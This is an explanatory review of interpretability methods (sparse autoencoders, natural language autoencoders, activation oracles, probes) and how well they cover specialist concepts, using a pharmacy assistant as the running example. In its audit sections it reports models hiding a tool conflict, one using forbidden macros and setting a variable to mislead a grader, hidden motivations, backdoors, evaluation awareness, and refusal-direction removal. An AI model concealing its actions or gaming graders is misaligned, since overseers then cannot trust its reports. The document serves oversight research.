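where z is the description that the first half writes for activation v, and R(z) is the activation that the second half rebuilds from the description. The second half learns by correcting its errors. The first learns by reinforcement: it writes candidate descriptions, and training favours those that lead to a better reconstruction.

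Good reconstruction doesn't require the sentences to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both halves on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. To get these summaries, they ask Opus to imagine what a language model would track at the end of a passage. One sample answer in their prompt, "medical case history following standard SOAP format" (a common layout for clinical notes), describes the type of document but not the drug or the dose. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

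The reconstruction target also has much the same weakness as an SAE's. If a description of the toy activation captured everything except the pounds, the rebuilt activation would be off by about 2% of the squared length. An error that small is easy to miss when the finished NLAs leave 20–40% of variance unexplained. A free-text description can mention any concept, but training still gives little reward for mentioning one with a small effect on the activation.

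One advantage of the NLA is that it starts as a copy of the inspected model, with much of what that model has learned. The Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden motivation had acquired that motivation partly from documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. None of those documents were in the NLA's training text, yet its descriptions sometimes named the study. An SAE trained on generic text had features for individual habits but none for their common cause. Because an NLA starts as a copy, one made from the pharmacy's assistant would start with whatever drug names the assistant has learned.

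The choice of layer also matters. Descriptions from an NLA two-thirds of the way through the same model mentioned specific biases but never the reward model behind them. Someone reading only those descriptions would have had no sign that anything was missing.

### Blind spots and missing words

If a translator never learned to express a concept, its descriptions will leave the concept out or replace it with something vaguer. A reader who sees only the description can't tell this apart from an activation that doesn't contain the concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which examines blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles, separates whether the activation contains the information from whether the oracle can put it into words.

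A probe can help tell these apart. If it distinguishes pounds from kilograms in the assistant's activations and the oracle doesn't, the error probably comes from the oracle. But the hospital would need a probe for every concept it worried about, and pharmacists would have to list those concepts. The hospital would therefore still need a domain vocabulary to check the oracle, even though free description was supposed to make one unnecessary.

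Ordinary wording can be ambiguous even when the translator has learned the concept. "A dose of 500 milligrams" could mean one dose or the total for the day, and a pharmacist must know which. The translator would then give the same description for two activations that differ in this respect. With an NLA, the pharmacist could write both versions, "per dose" and "per day", and see whether the NLA's second half rebuilds different activations from them. If the rebuilt activations are nearly the same, adding the expert's words to the description won't help.

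Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edits of this kind to test whether a description corresponds to something that affects the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but revealed in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a description is wrong.

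Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the possibility that a model with an implanted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) can't describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. They are unsure how often this happens. However, when they compared NLA claims with SAE features, the claims were often more specific, so plain language is not always coarser than a dictionary.

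### Invented details and the checks for them

A false description is harder to notice than a missing one because it reads as fluently as a true one. The NLA for Opus 4.6, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Across many such texts, claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. This is a problem for the pharmacy, where a description could correctly identify the theme as "a child's medication" but get the unit wrong.

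Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several checks:

- Claims about the input can simply be compared with the input. False ones were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training.
- Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this is too noisy to settle any single claim.
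- Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affects the reconstruction, so the two halves are probably not relying heavily on a private code.

The first of these can't be applied to claims about what the model represents beyond its input, which is usually what an overseer wants to know. The reliability figures for recurrence and deletion also come from claims about the input, so it is uncertain whether they hold for claims that go beyond it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes continuing debate about how much of the output of such methods goes beyond the input text.

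Oracles need further checks because the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model represents its situation as "evaluation or deployment", then swaps the two words and averages the results, in case the oracle favours whichever option comes last. The pharmacy could do the same with pounds and kilograms, and should also ask about notes where the answer is known to be kilograms.

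In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But a monitor that writes descriptions would need a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per description, reading every token of a 400-token note would produce 200,000 tokens. Reading only a sample risks missing something. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, NLA readings of 50 random tokens per transcript less often revealed that the model suspected a test than its own written answers did.

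### How close the tests come to medicine, code and robotics

None of the experiments above measures what share of a pharmacist's or a programmer's concepts a translator can express. The closest to medicine is an audit in which Karvonen and colleagues examined models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same harmless prompt, and an AI agent used the oracle's answer to guess what had changed. The agent's average score was 2 out of 5, about the same as with an existing method. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the field but not that anything was wrong with the advice.

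The evidence involving code comes from Anthropic's audits. In one case, researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The free-form NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. To check this, the researchers used a fixed dictionary of SAE features and traced which ones had influenced the answer. They found one for numbers ending in 91 that was already active while the model read the problem, which supported the explanation from the NLA descriptions.

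In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. That finding is valuable in an audit, but a general vocabulary should already cover concealment, and the case gives little idea of how the NLA would handle an integer overflow or a missing unit conversion.

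Both groups worked only with language models. A translator for the dispenser would also have to describe arm movements, many of which have no natural wording.

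## Testing whether a general dictionary covers a specialist field

Before the hospital trains a medical dictionary or adds to a general one, it should check whether the general one already covers pharmacy. The easiest tests need only unlabelled text from the field. They measure how much of the variance in the activations the dictionary reproduces, how well the model works when the reconstructions replace its activations, and how much of the remaining error follows a simple pattern. The overseer then needs a list of concepts with labelled examples. Preparing it takes pharmacists' time, but testing against such a list is the only direct way to find out whether a particular concept is missing.

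### Variance explained

The overseer runs the model on a sample of pharmacy notes, saves the activations and computes

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̂ is again the reconstruction of activation x, and x̄ is the mean activation. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The same calculation on ordinary web text gives a baseline, and a much lower score on the notes is a warning.

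A dictionary normally fits somewhat less well when it is used on text or a model it wasn't trained on. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on broad text for six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from broad text to chat transcripts raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the original model to its chat version added another 2–3%.

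A small drop is weak evidence of coverage, though. Suppose the hospital samples a million tokens of notes, of which 100 are weights in pounds. For simplicity, suppose also that every token has the same variance as the toy activation from the pharmacy example, about 46.5. A dictionary with a pounds feature explains 99% of the variance, leaving an average squared error of 0.465. Deleting that feature raises the squared error by 1.32 on each of the 100 tokens, but raises the average over all million tokens by only 0.00013.

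| Measured on | With the pounds feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All million tokens | 99.0000% | 98.9997% |
| Only the 100 weights in pounds | 99.9% | 97.0% |

The overall score is useless here. Scoring the 100 tokens separately helps a little, but someone must already suspect that pounds are the problem, and 97% still looks good.

*PSF-Med* (2026), which studies why medical vision-language models change their answers when someone rewords a question, applies a public general dictionary of about 16,000 features to MedGemma 4B. With about 77 features active per token, the dictionary leaves 0.54% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained, which the paper describes as faithful reconstruction. The reconstruction may be faithful for the activations as a whole but still miss some medical concepts.

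A few unusual tokens can also inflate the score. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the tokens marking the start of a user's message have much larger activations than others, and it excludes special tokens from its evaluations. Suppose 1% of tokens have 10,000 times the variance of the rest. A dictionary that reproduces those tokens perfectly but only half of the variance on the others would still score 99.5%. An overseer comparing two published scores should therefore check which tokens each one includes.

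### Loss recovered

Some errors in the activations matter more to the model than others. To measure this, the overseer replaces the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, lets the model continue, and checks how well it predicts the next token. The measure is the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. O'Neill and colleagues use the standard formula:

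loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstructions in place, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activations.

Replacing a model's activations with zeros damages it so badly that nearly any dictionary looks good by comparison. *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested two dictionaries on each other's data. Both had 32,768 features and read the same layer of the same small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each was trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile, a broad collection of mostly web text, and the other from chat transcripts.

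| Trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.39 |
| Web text | Chat | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.50 |
| Web text | Web text | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.28 |
| Chat | Web text | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.62 |

On chat, the two dictionaries differ by only about one percentage point in loss recovered. The difference is easier to see in the added loss, L_SAE minus L_model. The probability of the correct next token falls by about a third (as a geometric average) with the chat dictionary and by about 40% with the web-text dictionary. The gap looks small in loss recovered because that measure scales the added loss against the increase from replacing the activations with zeros, which is about 10. Each figure comes from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, so small differences may be noise.

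The last row shows that a specialised dictionary can do worse outside its specialty. On web text, the chat dictionary adds more than twice as much loss as the general one. A hospital that replaced its general dictionary with a medical one should expect some added loss on everything that isn't medical, including the code its assistant writes.

Lieberum and colleagues measured the added loss for their general dictionaries on different parts of the Pile. It was lowest on a set of mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers suggest that the mathematics problems were easy because they are so formulaic, and that Europarl was hard because the training text was mostly English. A technical field isn't necessarily difficult for a general dictionary, so the hospital can't predict the result for clinical notes from how specialised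 they seem.

Loss and variance explained can also give different results. When Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on the original Gemma 2 9B to its chat version, the loss rose almost as little as with dictionaries trained on the chat version, but the original model's dictionaries explained less of the variance. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning adds some chat-specific features that barely affect the next token. If so, a dictionary can score well on loss and still miss the kind of concept an auditor is looking for, one that the model represents but doesn't yet act on.

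Averaging hides rare failures here too. If the missing pounds feature cut the probability of a correct unit conversion from 90% to 10% at 100 places in a million tokens, it would add about 0.0002 to the average loss, compared with 0.39 for the better dictionary on chat. The hospital would learn more by running the assistant on a few hundred dosing tasks with the reconstructions in place and checking the doses. The equivalent test for the dispenser is whether the arm still completes its task, which good reconstruction does not guarantee.

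### Predicting the leftover error

As the toy example showed, a missing feature's contribution stays in the leftover error, e = x − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this error a linear map can predict from the activation. They looked for the matrix B that minimises

average of ‖e − Bx‖²

and then measured R², the share of the variation in the error that Bx predicts on fresh tokens.

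In the toy example, only the pounds feature contributes to the fourth number in the activation. That number therefore gives the strength of "pounds", so a matrix applied to the activation can predict most of the error caused by the missing feature. Errors from the SAE's own mistakes, such as activating the wrong features, are usually harder to predict this way.

Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary and layer, and predicted a smaller share for dictionaries with more features or more active features per token. They then trained new SAEs separately on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. The SAEs trained on the unpredictable part produced worse reconstructions and less interpretable features.

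A high R² on pharmacy notes would therefore suggest that the dictionary lacks features that an additional dictionary could learn, although it wouldn't show what they are. The overseer can get some idea by reading the tokens with the largest errors. If most of them are drug names or abbreviations for dosing schedules, the missing features are probably medical. Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a larger general dictionary may not fix these errors.

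A low R² is less informative. If pounds appear in 100 of every million tokens, the 150,000 tokens used to fit the matrix contain about 15 examples, too few to influence it much. The linear test measures missing structure in aggregate, so rare concepts have little effect on the result, as with the two averages before it.

### Recall on a list of concepts

The overseer has to check rare but important concepts by name. Pharmacists list these concepts and mark which notes contain each one. The overseer then tries to match every concept to features in the dictionary.

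Klotz and colleagues do this for images, treating each feature as either on or off. They first pick the feature whose on-off pattern best matches the human labels, and set aside the positive cases it finds. They repeat this on the remaining positive cases until they have three features or adding another no longer raises the F1 score. The group counts as active if any of its features is active. Their preferred version weights precision above recall when choosing each feature, because later features can catch cases that earlier ones missed.

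They also train a probe for each concept on the original activations, which gives an approximate ceiling. An overseer can combine the two into one figure:

concept recall = concepts matched by a small group of features / concepts a probe can read

Klotz and colleagues average the F1 scores instead of counting matches, but a count is easier to act on. As with activation oracles, if the probe can detect "pounds" but the dictionary's features can't, the problem is probably in the dictionary. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the unit at this layer, or there may be too few labelled notes, and a medical dictionary is unlikely to help in either case. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the concept, so the count only approximates coverage.

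With so many features to choose from, some will match the labels by luck. If each feature in a dictionary of 73,728 switched on at random in half of all notes, about 72 would perfectly match the labels on ten notes. With twenty labelled notes, the expected number drops to 0.07. Real features are not this random, but the overseer should still choose the features on one set of notes, score them on another, and subtract an untrained dictionary's score, as Klotz and colleagues do.

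All the trained dictionaries scored well below the probes on bird markings, using activations from the vision model CLIP. Scores were notably higher for everyday objects such as cars and umbrellas, which the researchers attribute to a smaller set of more distinct concepts. Most specialist vocabularies are more like the bird markings. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), a related study of human-chosen concepts in images, found that coverage rose substantially when more features could be active at once, but that enlarging the dictionary eventually stopped helping.

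Comparing a trained SAE with one whose directions are random can change the conclusion. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite imagery into a list of numbers for each ten-metre patch of ground. They compared the features with 20 groups of concepts from published maps, such as water and cropland. 88% of the features matched at most one group, while the median original number matched 12. An SAE with fixed random directions produced the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence that training found these concepts. Training mainly improved reconstruction, leaving about one-eighth as much variance unexplained. Most of the trained SAEs' features matched none of the 20 groups, and the maps partly contradict one another, so an expert list is an imperfect standard too.

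A concept may also pass on one dataset and fail on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 SAEs on several datasets for one concept, whether the model recognises that a question has an answer. They report that probes on the model's activations outperformed SAE features. Notes from one clinic therefore can't establish that a general dictionary covers the concept of pounds.

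### A safety concept missing from web text

Kissane and colleagues applied a recall test to a single concept in 2024, refusal. Earlier work by Arditi and others had found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model declines a harmful request. Researchers get this direction by averaging the activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones:

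r = average x (harmful) − average x (harmless)

Kissane and colleagues passed all the activations through a dictionary, computed the same difference from the reconstructions, and compared the two directions. If the dictionary had lost the concept, the two directions would differ.

The dictionary trained on chat reproduced the refusal direction much more accurately than the one trained on web text. It took more than 32 web-text features to approximate the direction better than a single chat feature did. Two of the three most important chat features were active just before the model refused. Of the top three web-text features, one was often active at the end of the assistant's answers and another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

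On the standard tests, these two dictionaries differed by only about six points in variance explained and one point in loss recovered. An auditor could not have told from either figure that a central safety concept was hard to find.

The experiment also helps answer whether a concept gets a feature because it is common in the model's training text or in the SAE's, which Templeton and colleagues had to leave open. Both dictionaries decompose activations from the same model, so the difference must come from the SAE's text. For refusal, at least, the choice of text mattered more than the version of the model, since a dictionary trained on chat activations from the original base model did better than one trained on web-text activations from the chat model.

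This was an interim report on one very small model, with an older SAE design and only one dictionary per dataset. Later work by Galichin and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B suggests that the concept may be spread across many features of a general dictionary rather than missing from it. Their best 64 general features reproduced the refusal direction only partly, with a cosine of 0.51. But removing this partial direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction. A researcher can therefore use the 64 features together to control the model, but an auditor reading their labels one at a time would probably miss what they have in common.

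The hospital can use this test without matching any features. It can take the pairs of notes that differ only in the unit and compute the average difference between the pounds and kilograms versions before and after reconstruction. If the dictionary shrinks that difference or changes its direction, it handles the unit badly, whatever its overall score.

### A medical dictionary against Gemma Scope

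O'Neill and colleagues made the most direct comparison of general and medical dictionaries in August 2025. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, using 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. The matching Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of general text, about 80 to 330 times as much. The medical dictionaries still had a 15–20% advantage in variance explained at every sparsity level tested, and they recovered more of the loss.

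O'Neill and colleagues also ran the linear test on Gemma-2-9b. The matrix could predict less of the medical dictionaries' error than of Gemma Scope's, which supports the claim that Gemma Scope leaves learnable medical structure behind. But after adding the best linear correction to each reconstruction, they found more unexplained variance with the medical dictionaries than with Gemma Scope. They interpret this as a sign that the medical dictionaries had already captured the simple structure. By their own definition, though, it also means that Gemma Scope reproduces medical activations better than the medical dictionaries do when each is paired with a matrix. The matrix has no labels, so it doesn't help anyone read the activations, but the result suggests that much of the general dictionary's gap is simple to fill.

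The sample labels show the difference most clearly:

| Medical dictionary | Score | Gemma Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Used" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The term "often" | 0.98 |
| Words for exceptions and inclusions | 0.92 | Articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
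| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | Medical images and imaging | 0.91 |

Over the full published samples, the ten medical labels and the nine general ones both average a score of 0.95. The advantage of the medical labels is their subject matter. A pharmacist can use a feature for mononucleosis but has little use for one for "often", however accurate its label is. Some medical features are still fairly shallow. One with a score of 0.97 responds to the "lapse" in "prolapse", whether the text is about a heart valve or a uterus.

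O'Neill and colleagues report higher label scores for the medical dictionaries overall, but they compared a medical dictionary of about 65,000 features with a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 32,000. Size alone could change the scores, since larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features. They also scored only features with at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens. This excludes the rarest features, which are the main reason for training a specialised dictionary.

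The label scores have a more basic problem because they come from the same text that trained the medical dictionaries. The largest dictionary has about a million features, or one for every 47 training tokens, so it could easily fit details specific to that text. The text is also very uniform, since about 94% of the examples come from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions and O'Neill and colleagues put every example into the same format. Part of the gain in variance explained could therefore come from learning the format of multiple-choice exams. A dictionary of the same size trained on law exams and tested on the medical ones would have helped to separate the effect of format from that of medical content.

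O'Neill and colleagues do not report how the medical dictionaries perform outside medicine, though Kissane and colleagues' figures suggest they would do worse there. The paper's discussion says that steering with the medical features (changing them to alter the model's behaviour) gives more precise control, but it reports no steering experiment or results. O'Neill and colleagues also did not check both dictionaries for a fixed list of medical concepts. Gemma Scope may well have a mononucleosis feature, especially in its million-feature version, and the published samples can't rule this out.

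Good evidence shows that a small amount of medical text can produce many medical features, cheaply enough that a hospital could try it. The evidence on whether the general dictionary lacked those concepts is much weaker.

### When the model changes as well

A hospital would probably fine-tune its assistant on its own records, which changes both the model and the text. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) examines this combination for images. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small set of added weights. The study compares three pairings: the original CLIP with a generic SAE, the fine-tuned CLIP with the same SAE, and the fine-tuned CLIP with an SAE trained for the new domain.

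The generic SAE became less reliable as the new images differed more from ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly everyday photographs. Its reconstructions got worse, as did classification based on them, and its features distinguished less well between classes. Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations recovered much of the loss. Because the new SAE was trained on both the changed model and the changed images, the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Galichin and colleagues' results for chat suggest that the change in data usually matters more than the change in model.

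The study also warns against judging features by their strongest examples. In an unfamiliar domain, a feature can respond to nearly everything, yet its few strongest examples can still look consistent. The study's proposed score therefore penalises features that are active across many classes. In the pharmacy, it would penalise a "paediatric dose" feature that was also active on most adult prescriptions.

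Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their SAE for CLIP was trained on ImageNet but generalised to shifted and finer-grained datasets. Concepts already in the original model could explain most of the gain from adapting CLIP. But they adapted CLIP by adding learnable prompts, which may disturb its activations less than LoRA does. A hospital that only changes its assistant's instructions has a better chance of keeping its general dictionary than one that retrains the assistant on its own records. After retraining, a hospital should run the tests again on the new model.

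## Adding what a general dictionary lacks

If the tests show that the general dictionary handles pharmacy badly, the hospital has four alternatives to starting over. It can train a small add-on, retrain the dictionary on text from the field, adjust part of it with a few hundred examples, or set dictionaries aside and train a detector for each concept that worries its pharmacists. Training an add-on requires a lot of text but no list of concepts, whereas training detectors requires very little beyond that list and some labelled notes.

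### Training an add-on on the errors

When the pounds feature was missing from the toy dictionary, the leftover error pointed almost exactly in the missing direction. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, turn this into a method called SAE Boost. They freeze a general dictionary, run it on text from one field, and compute its error on each activation, e = x − x̂. A second, smaller SAE then learns to predict that error from the activation:

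ê = D σ(Ex + b)

Here E, b and D are the new SAE's encoder weights, offsets and feature directions, and σ keeps only the strongest features. Training makes ‖e − ê‖² as small as possible while keeping few features active. The overseer then reads both dictionaries together, as

x ≈ x̂ + ê

and can add another term for each further field. The add-on has no constant term, so it changes nothing when none of its features is active.

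In the toy activation, pounds accounts for about 3% of the squared length but about 97% of the leftover. Body weight and childhood no longer take up places, because the general dictionary already covers them.

Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on layer 24 of two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each add-on had 1,024 features, about five of them active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens from its field.

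| Field | Model | Variance explained before | With add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Chemistry | Llama | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian text | Qwen | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| Russian text | Llama | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| UN debates | Qwen | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| UN debates | Llama | 66.8% | 75.6% |

The add-ons brought chemistry and Russian up to roughly the level of general web text, where the Qwen dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance. On general text, a single add-on changed both the variance explained and the next-token loss by less than 1%. All three together reduced the variance explained by less than one percentage point, which suggests that a hospital could run separate add-ons for notes and code at the same time.

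Retraining the whole Qwen dictionary on UN debates did better on those debates, at 85.0%, but its score on general text fell to 51.5%. Adding 1,024 new features directly to the old dictionary and training only those worked about as well as the add-on. It did slightly better in chemistry and Russian, though it used more active features per token. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training extra features on the field's text while keeping the old ones fixed, and the exact method matters less.

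Add-ons usually fail because they are trained on too little text. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, an add-on could lower the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. The damage nearly disappeared after about 200 million tokens, four times as many as O'Neill and colleagues used for an entire medical dictionary. At 400 tokens per note, 200 million tokens is half a million notes, which a hospital group may have but a single pharmacy won't.

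It is less clear how many of the new features stand for concepts that the general dictionary lacked. Koriagin and colleagues took five chemistry features and found the general features closest in direction to each. For "oxygen in chemical contexts", the nearest three concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. This suggests that the general dictionary had no single feature for the concept, but several general features might still express it together, as happened with refusal in Gemma-2-2B. The add-on's labels also scored higher on detection than the general labels, at 0.75 against 0.67, but they were tested on chemistry text and the general labels on web text, so the scores are not directly comparable.

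### Specialised dictionaries for rare concepts

An add-on is still trained to minimise average error, so it learns features for common drug names and abbreviations before it learns one for a rare unit. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) change both the training text and how the error is averaged. They start with a small sample of text from the field, search a general corpus for similar passages, and fine-tune a general dictionary on those passages.

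In a physics test on Gemma-2b, the researchers started with a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used search to expand it to 13.9 million tokens of web text. They compared keyword search with dense retrieval. In dense retrieval, a separate model turns each passage into a vector, and the search picks passages whose vectors point in a similar direction to the sample's. A web page about working out a toddler's dose could then match a pharmacy note even if the two share hardly any words. Dense retrieval led to better reconstructions than keyword search, which did especially badly on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the sample itself improved results on similar text but worsened them on the other format, probably because the dictionary fitted the sample's format. The experiments took less than 12 hours on four Nvidia A6000 chips.

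The hospital would need only a handful of its own notes for this, so most patient records could stay out of the training data. But real clinical shorthand is probably scarce on the web, so the search may find little of it.

The second change replaces the average loss over a batch of N examples with a tilted loss:

tilted loss = (1/t) log[(1/N)(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N))]

Each L is the ordinary loss on one example. When t is near zero, the objective is close to the average of these losses. As t grows, the objective approaches the largest loss in the batch, and training concentrates on the examples that the dictionary reproduces worst.

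Suppose one token in a batch of 1,000 is a measurement in pounds with a loss of 1.38, and the other 999 each have a loss of 0.1. In ordinary training, the pounds token gets 0.1% of the weight when the dictionary is updated. Its share rises to about 0.4% with t at 1, and to 99.7% with t at 10.

In the physics test, tilted training produced features for more of the rare words, judged by the output words each feature promotes. Another language model could also predict the features' activity more accurately from their labels. Without the tilt, the specialised dictionaries' labels were no better than the baseline's.

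However, the formula gives more weight to hard examples, whether or not they matter. One garbled line from a scanned prescription could dominate a batch, just as the pounds did. Muhamed and colleagues also warn that training can be numerically unstable and converge slowly at high t, and they find that tilted training broadens coverage but loses some fine control.

Their best-known result uses no tilt. The researchers used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, to train a classifier on the very small open model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They then switched off the features most responsible for the classifier's reliance on gender and tested it on a balanced set. Before this change, its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among male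 professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, was 24.4%.

| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut, then specialised | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The much-quoted gain of 12.5% is the difference of 12.5 percentage points between the first two rows. Retraining the classifier shrinks it to half a point. Gender is also not a rare concept, and the researchers chose the features using gender labels from the balanced data, which a real user might not have. The cut-down dictionaries are closer to the hospital's problem because their features are missing, and there the specialised version stays 31 points ahead even after retraining. But those features are missing only because the researchers kept just the first 4,096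 in the list.

### Adjusting a dictionary with a few hundred examples

A hospital with little text can leave most of the dictionary unchanged. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which concerns image generators, adapts an SAE to a new domain with at most 900 stored activations for each position in the model. It tunes only the decoder and keeps the encoder fixed, so the features respond to the same inputs as before and an overseer can probably keep their labels.

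For the same reason, decoder tuning can't add a concept. If two notes activate the same features at the same strengths, any decoder will give them the same reconstruction. Suppose half the hospital's notes record weight in pounds and the dictionary has no feature for the unit. Tuning could add half the pounds direction to the "body weight" feature's direction, which would halve the average squared error from the missing concept. The dictionary's score would rise, but the overseer still couldn't tell the two units apart. Decoder tuning suits a dictionary whose features activate on the right concepts in a new field but reconstruct them badly.

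Training only on the concepts that a vocabulary misses can be worse than doing nothing. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a language model that expresses features in text. Further training on the features it had missed fixed 26 of them but broke 304 others. In another version, mixing in features that the model already handled reduced the number broken from 581 to 417, but didn't fix any more of the missed ones. That system is not an SAE, but the hospital should take the same precaution with any adapted vocabulary and test both the old and new concepts.

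### Simple probes against dictionary features

A dictionary may be unnecessary for a concept that somebody can already name. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and other probes on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

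To keep the comparison fair, the researchers simulated choosing from a set of methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on fresh test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result.

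The researchers had expected SAEs to help when data was poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE features did not improve performance on average in any of these conditions, and they often generalised worse to altered data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was never active on its French translation.

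An earlier Anthropic report had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this: SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks when the ordinary probes used only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens.

One reason to expect this is that an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activation, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. If the dictionary has lost the distinction between pounds and kilograms, a classifier that uses only its features can't recover it, but a probe on the activations might.

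Peng and colleagues nevertheless defend SAEs. They argue that the negative results all come from tasks where someone names the concept in advance, and that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how much attention each headline received, and had a language model label those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE. Unreliable features did little harm because the researchers could then check each hypothesis by directly marking which headlines contained the concept, a step that a monitor lacks.

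Kantamneni and colleagues' work suggests that ordinary probes can make some discoveries too. The researchers used an SAE feature to find a flaw in a dataset for telling AI writing from human writing: the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. They then found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly. But a probe combines everything useful for its task into one direction, whereas an SAE can separate several causes.

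On either view, the hospital should train a probe for pounds. But Peng and colleagues' defence makes a dictionary's coverage more important, because someone trying to discover what a model represents about pharmacy needs a medical dictionary more than someone monitoring a known risk does.

Labels can also make a relevant feature hard to find. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, the feature that best picked out Italy had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

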